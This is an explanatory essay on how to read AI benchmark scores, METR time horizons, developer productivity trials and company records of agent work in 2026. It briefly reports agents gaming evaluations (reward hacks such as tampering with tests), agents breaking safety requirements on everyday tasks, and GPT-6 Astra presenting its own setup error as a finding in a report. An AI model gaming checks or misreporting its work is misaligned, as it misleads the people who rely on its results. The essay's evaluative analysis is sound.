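OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created around the time of this model. AGI is a hypothetical AI that can learn and reason as people do.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, found that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did.

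Astra reached 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", a harness that OpenAI's rivals can't use. With the benchmark's standard harness it scored 62.7%.

The right figure depends on the claim. The 99.9% is evidence that somebody can build a system around Astra that solves these puzzles almost perfectly. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can use the same harness. It is also the better measure of what the model does by itself, since a custom harness can handle part of the task, for example by recording every move so that the model doesn't have to remember them. However, a standard harness may understate the ability of a model that learned to work with different tools.

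The score also changed before the public saw it. Live Science cites a report in Fortune that an advance draft for journalists gave 98.6%. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0%, then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different prompts, harnesses or computing power to find the highest score.

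The increase from 98.6% to 99.9% should barely affect what a reader believes about Astra, and a corrected mistake could explain it. The 37-point gap between harnesses matters far more. But the revisions suggest that OpenAI had several results to choose from, and a reader can't tell how it chose.

In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". In a blog post, he wrote that Astra represented "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that the foundation was not claiming it was AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. It said this before seeing Astra's result, so it can't have invented the limit to play down the score.

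Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Astra scored lower than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

These findings mostly don't contradict OpenAI's results, which showed gains of 10% to 20% over Sol and the leading rivals in specialised areas. Live Science says they do, but the two sets of tests cover different tasks, and a model can improve a great deal at mathematics and computer security while its average over a broader mix stays flat. The flat average does count against Brockman's suggestion, because a model that had become generally intelligent should have improved at most things, including customer support.

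Cost comparisons were just as uneven. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, and Artificial Analysis found Astra about 75% more expensive per task on general tests. On software engineering tests, though, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol, which would make it slightly cheaper.

### Evidence that the gains are real

Benchmark scores can also reflect real progress in AI. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

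Epoch revised Tier 4 between the two scores, so they come from slightly different tests, but the revision is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points. Luck is also very unlikely to explain it, because picking the best of many runs usually adds a few points. Even the change of harness on ARC-AGI-3 added only 37 points.

Leaked answers are a more serious worry, since a model that had memorised every solution could score 100%. The best evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since proved new theorems, which had no existing proofs to leak.

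The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one of them. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and how capable each model is. It chooses all these values together to best fit the results. The index doesn't require results for every model on every benchmark, so Epoch can add harder benchmarks when the old ones saturate.

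Astra scored 169 on this index, a record at the time, even though Artificial Analysis found no improvement on its own index. The two indexes use different benchmarks and combine them differently, so someone could praise or criticise Astra by picking the one that suited them. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch had reported in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate a 5-point gain would take about four months, and this one came about two months after Astra's launch.

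Comparing the sizes of such gains is risky. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale. A rise from 155 to 169 on Epoch's index may therefore not be the same improvement as a rise from 141 to 155. The index is more useful for seeing that models are improving and which are ahead than for judging whether progress is speeding up.

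An index also inherits the bias of its benchmarks. If nearly all of them use tasks that are easy to mark, their average won't show how well models do on tasks that are hard to mark.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes probably the best-known chart of AI progress. It shows each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time the task takes a person, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete successfully.

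METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR did this before its November 2026 update. It first collected over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as possible with the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, METR set the length at the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length was two hours. For some tasks, METR had no reliable times and used experts' estimates.

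METR thinks these lengths are probably too long, because its testers knew less about each task than a professional would about similar work in their own job. But METR also leaves out the people who failed, some of whom might have needed much longer, which would make the lengths too short.

METR runs an agent six times on each task, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the agent passes without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test. They also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish.

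The results are a mixture of successes and failures at many task lengths, so METR fits a smooth curve to them. The curve is logistic, which means it slopes down in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

METR chooses h and b to fit the results. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

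How much a model seems to have improved can depend on the choice of success threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured by December 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The model had therefore hardly improved at tasks people could trust it to finish, despite its large gains on long tasks that it might fail.

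With those two figures, b is about 0.58. The curve then gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task, which is quite a slow decline. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure isn't reliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a newly hired person or a freelancer could do in that time, and found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the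 whole result instead of relying on an automatic check, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two hours of any job.

### How fast the horizon is growing

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate 50% horizons from METR's chart:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
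| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table suggests a similar pace from GPT-4 to o1, with a doubling about every six months, and a faster one from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling every three to four months.

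The later figure is much less certain, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since GPT-5 if the true figure was at the bottom of that range, and about every six weeks if it was at the top. David Rein of METR told people that the group was serious when it called the measurement extremely noisy.

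The interval was so wide because METR's tasks were nearly saturated. METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate the length at which the model starts failing, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the group had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. METR (2026) had already moved to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, with most of the new figures falling within the old margins of error. By May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

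*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's assumption of a logistic curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend, because solving one more task pushes a model's horizon up along the same line. Developers also work to improve their models on this kind of task.

Part of this argument is right. Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of several lengths (one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on), and each new model masters one more length than the last. The number of correct answers rises by ten each time, which is steady growth, but the time horizon doubles, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are accurate, so the word "exponential" depends a lot on the choice of hours as the unit, which is the problem Lewis describes.

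But the choice of curve doesn't change which tasks a model solves. If new models had stopped improving in 2025, the line would have gone flat. The ability to do tasks that take a person twelve hours also matters more to employers than ten extra marks on a test. The chart is good evidence that agents can handle much longer software tasks than they could in 2023, but weak evidence about whether the doubling time is four months or six.

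### The November 2026 update

METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose longer title adds "and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is closer to the pace since o1 than to the seven months in METR's 2025 paper.

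METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, which should help with saturation. It also added open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newer models are improving even at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A model can apparently clear this bar without producing anything METR would use. Many human designs also fail, so readers would need to know how often METR's staff find a colleague's first draft useful to interpret the rating.

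It's hard to tell how fast models are improving at such tasks. A program can mark a coding task thousands of times, but METR can judge only as many designs as the researchers have time to review, and the researchers may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

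Results from inside companies also show a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do at work.

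### Running the same task three times

Two agents with the same average score can differ in reliability. Suppose each succeeds in 60% of its attempts at ten tasks. The first always completes the same six and fails the other four. The second has a 60% chance on every task, so it will complete a given task three times in a row only about 22% of the time. A user can learn which six tasks to give the first agent, but has to check all of the second agent's work.

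Repeating a test under identical conditions helps separate a model's ability from chance. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks, runs each task three times. Researchers from Hugging Face, Red Hat and the University of California, Berkeley, among others, built it using more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents. In the tests, agents work with emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats. Some of this material is out of date, and some of the messages are phishing attempts.

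UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which reports on a TechCrunch story, says that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts overall.

The agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, and even in about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. In one task, they failed to allow for collecting a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts.

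Running an agent three times and taking the majority answer helps most when the agent is usually right and makes only occasional mistakes, so it would do much less for the first problem than for the second. If the runs are independent, at least two of three would remember the child only 11% of the time. At least two of three would get the bills right 64% of the time, up from 60% for a single run, but still too low to leave the payments unchecked.

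ShellBench also ran the models in five harnesses. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Overall, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, but the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. ShellBench didn't test the models in the companies' own consumer apps, so people who use those could see better or worse results.

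### Questions to ask about a score

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 84% on a coding benchmark, up from 79% for its previous one. These questions would help a reader decide how much that means:

- Did the same people test both models, with the same harness and computing power? If the 79% is a year old, some of the gain may come from better software around the model.
- How many tasks does the benchmark have? With 100 tasks, luck could easily produce a 5-point difference. With 1,000, it rarely would.
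- Is the 84% an average or the best run, and how many tasks did the model complete every time?
- When did the tasks become public? If that was before the company trained the new model, a good result on newly written tasks would be more convincing.
- Who marked the answers? A program may pass code that an experienced developer would refuse to use.
- Which results are missing? It is worth checking whether a benchmark from the company's last launch chart has disappeared from this one.
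- Can customers buy the version that scored 84%, and what does it cost per task?
- What do the benchmark's organisers say that a high score means, and did they say it before the model got one?

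## Controlled trials and records of real work

A benchmark score shows that a model can complete a task set for it, but not whether people finish their own work sooner with the model's help. A randomised controlled trial can test that, and METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon chart, ran the best-known one in early 2025.

### Sixteen programmers and a coin flip

METR recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects, whose code is public, for the study reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

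Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported their working time, including time spent on corrections a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

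In METR's trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The experts METR consulted made less accurate forecasts, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

METR had good reason to fix the list of tasks before the coin flip. Earlier studies of programmers at work counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found gains of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, because it tends to write longer code. When the programmers in METR's trial could use AI, they took longer to finish their tasks but wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work, so a study that counted lines would have found a large gain.

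The programmers could judge fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made it feel faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") that the study couldn't yet explain the gap.

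METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the slowdown may have been slight. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving that participants reported. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudged their speed than that they slowed down by any particular amount.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a newcomer needs to know about them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code.

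### A result with a date on it

Summarizing this trial as "AI makes programmers slower" omits the programmers, the projects and the date. IBM's article introduces the finding in roughly those terms, as one that overturned the industry's story about coding assistants. The people it interviewed were more careful. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, thought the result was relevant but said nobody should conclude from it that AI is useless, and pointed out that the Claude 4 models were already much better than the ones in the trial. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, written days after the paper appeared, made the same reservation but added that Claude 4 might turn out to be no different.

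Becker and colleagues had asked readers not to overgeneralise. They thought AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or on code they didn't know, and they expected better models to help even in the setting they had studied. They had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for the projects in their study, though the agents left out tests and documentation. Their review of earlier research also found that less experienced workers tend to gain the most from AI, and that some studies outside software had measured substantial gains.

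Quoting the 19% as a fact about the tools of 2026 goes beyond the evidence, as exaggerated claims at product launches do. The lesson about self-reports holds up better because it depends less on the model. Programmers who say that a new agent has made them three times faster are relying on the same kind of judgement that was wrong in 2025.

### The trial that ran out of control tasks

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among programmers. In February, METR (2026) reported on 57 programmers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, who had worked on more than 800 tasks.

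| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% slower | 2% to 39% slower |
| Returning programmers | 18% faster | 38% faster to 9% slower |
| New programmers | 4% faster | 15% faster to 9% slower |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also warned that the data were unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

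A study can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out jobs they don't want to do by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them, cuts three to an hour and a half, and cuts the last two to 12 minutes each, saving about 25% of the total time. If the programmer is unwilling to do the last two by hand and leaves them out of the study, the measured saving is only about 9%.

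METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Timing the work had become harder too, because programmers often did something else while an agent worked, or ran several agents at once.

Most of these problems push the estimate down, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the trial measured, though it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reader can reasonably believe that experienced programmers were faster with AI by early 2026, without putting a number on the speedup. The first trial alone would have given little reason to expect any speedup.

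The refusals are some evidence that AI had become a great help, since people turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing, but they aren't proof. People also keep tools that make work more pleasant, and many programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards although it had slowed them down. One participant in the second trial compared going back to the old way of working to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That explains a refusal well enough, but it doesn't show how much work gets done.

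The remedies all have drawbacks. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but those would be less realistic than people's own work. It could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from holding back tasks but lead even more of them to refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might be the best compromise. Until somebody runs one, evidence about current models has to come largely from records of ordinary work, which have no control group.

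### What OpenAI's agents finish

The most detailed public records of this kind come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand tasks to coding agents all day. In its report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks the agents finished without a person stepping in had risen from 23% in March to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share had risen from 13% to 35%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Some of the figures below come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

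| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all kinds | 69% |
| Analysis, all kinds | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

A headline writer could truthfully report that agents succeed at four-fifths of an AI researcher's tasks, or that they fail at three-quarters of them, depending on which row of the table the writer cites.

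OpenAI warned that part of the rise in agents' success rate since March may come from changes in what people delegate. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, their average success rate would be about 36% when monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks. If people learned that agents were good at monitoring and raised its share to three-fifths, the average would rise to about 57% with no improvement in the agents. Staff could also hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, in which case the rise understates the improvement. Publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work would help to separate improvement in the agents from changes in delegation.

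Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI said that the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, and that an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines the records, judged whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 100 tasks include 40 successes, 47 failures and 13 unclear cases, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 53%. OpenAI revised its method for the November report, so this range only illustrates the problem.

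OpenAI also announced in the September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "can" is easy to misread as meaning that the system does this reliably. If agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in October, they presumably finished a smaller share of the tasks that take days. "Under human direction" matters as well, because people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months to July.

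OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Its researchers used to take technical problems to other teams through an internal channel and at office hours. Posts to the channel fell during 2026, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that replaced it. Attendance at several teams' office hours dropped, and one team stopped holding them. Better documentation could explain some of this, but the declines fit well with the 72% success rate on technical questions.

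OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Nobody had to make these trades, though, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can be very wrong about what a tool does for them.

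Staff had mixed opinions about the quality of the work. Some complained of "AI slop", and tasks that seemed finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. The researchers who handle pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was theirs but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Such an anecdote is hard to weigh without knowing how many of Codex's other suggestions didn't help.

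### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Benchmarks suggest that the best agents can handle tasks lasting many hours. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that company records contradict this. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-style time horizons he predicts from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or almost nine hours in OpenAI's case.

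His OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google published results for only one period, so its nine-minute figure can't show a trend.

The choice of an 80% threshold has a large effect. METR's formula for a time horizon needs only two results to draw a curve, so a reader can fit it to OpenAI's own figures, treating the two-to-four-hour tasks as about 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as about 5.7. The fit gives these horizons:

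| Month | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October horizon at an 80% success rate happens to match Naam's figure, even though he made adjustments and this fit makes none. At a 50% success rate, the same agents have a horizon of more than two hours. Which figure matters depends on the work. A 50% success rate may be enough for somebody who can check a result in a minute, but somebody who can't check it needs a rate well above 80%.

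The threshold also changes how fast the agents seem to be improving. Naam says the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Between March and October, the fitted figures barely change at 80%, but at 50% they double about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart. The Claude Opus 4.5 results reported by The Decoder had the same pattern. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of tasks that produced it, so the contrast between thresholds is more reliable than the exact minutes.

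Using the 50% horizon for both sides narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Naam's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, a horizon of four hours at 80%. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a headline 50% figure of roughly 16 hours, which METR calls noisy. If the 50% horizon is usually about four times the 80% one on METR's tasks, the nine-hour prediction becomes about 35 hours, which is still about 16 times the two and a quarter hours in OpenAI's records.

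Part of the remaining gap comes from how each side measures task length. METR uses the time taken by skilled people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates are for work in its own systems, which its staff know well. Naam acknowledges this and notes that METR expected specialists to be up to ten times faster than its testers. If the full factor of ten applied here, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Both measures also rely heavily on guesswork. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January 2026 set, and estimated the others.

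The two sets of tasks also differ in kind. Unlike a benchmark task, a researcher's request may be vague, depend on a conversation from last week, or be unlikely to succeed but easy to try. When people try hard requests that may well fail, they lower even a good agent's success rate.

METR had already conceded much of this in its caveats about the time horizon. The disagreement is mostly with people who read the chart as a forecast of when agents will do a week's work in an office. Naam mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours by themselves. OpenAI's records are good evidence against applying that estimate to the work its researchers hand over, but they don't show that METR's measurements are wrong for METR's tasks.

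### Epoch's staff set the standard

Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks and marked the results by hand. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

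Epoch counts that as a failure because it would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work from an employee. The 65% doesn't mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Its final report presented those failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read only the report.

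In the next round, which Hong (2026) published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six models were tested and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An employer choosing between them by index score would have missed this difference. Hong also found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, tended to settle for their first attempt, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

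Whether work at 82% of the standard is useful depends on how long the remaining 18% takes to fix. If an article takes a person five hours to write, and checking and repairing the model's draft takes two, the draft saves three hours. If the repairs mean rethinking the argument, it may save nothing. Epoch's scores don't measure that time, so they can't show whether its staff would work faster with the models. METR's trials did measure whether people worked faster with AI, but only for programmers.

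Epoch is a small research organisation, and its tasks demand more judgement than much office work does. The models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. The average also leaves out some progress, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that models master, the score on the remaining tasks can stay low for years while people hand over more of their work.

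People still cite old results here too. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post offered a "starker counterpart" from the Remote Labor Index, a test using 240 real freelance projects. The best agent had automated 2.5% of the work, and GPT-5 had automated 1.7%. When the reader commented, GPT-5 was 15 months old and OpenAI had released much stronger models. Those figures apply to the agents of 2025, just as METR's 19% applies to the coding tools of that spring.

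### Anthropic's doubled pace

If AI speeds up the work of AI companies, their models should improve faster. On 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks with access to internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

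thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main evidence at length. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also interviewed about 15 members of staff and saw benchmark results for unreleased models, headcount, computing figures and internal surveys.

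METR's figure includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the published documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The article also reports METR's own doubts about the result. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

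METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that figure. Taken literally, it means that a company that doubled its speed would have become only about 20% faster without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these informal Slack polls very little weight, because people had answered them quickly and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and framing of a survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its own research on how hard it is to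 get accurate answers to such questions.

Readers of the public report have to take a great deal on trust. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions relied on the missing evidence, which they did. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it would also be convenient for a company about to sell shares, since investors like to hear that progress is speeding up.

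METR's judgement still counts for more than Anthropic's would. It takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and computing credits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised its host, finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR's staff didn't entirely agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and outsiders can't see what they disagreed about.

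Some experts had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's first trial, the experts had predicted too large a speed-up. Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away, which goes well beyond the report. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, not working by itself.

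The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic increased its spending and other inputs. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in these inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only one input, the growth of training compute. More researchers, more computing power for experiments or more spending on data could all have contributed. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with the leading models, which is easier than extending the lead.

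OpenAI's figures give some support to that view. Its researchers also use agents heavily, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at customer prices. Yet OpenAI's internal index of its models has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch measured for the best models since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, and even that difference may not be real because the two indexes use different benchmarks. If AI assistance alone doubled the pace of progress, OpenAI should probably have seen a larger gain. Anthropic may use its models better, or it may have grown faster in other ways during the same months. Anthropic's headcount and computing figures, which METR has seen but the public can't, would help show which.

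## Adoption figures: who keeps using it

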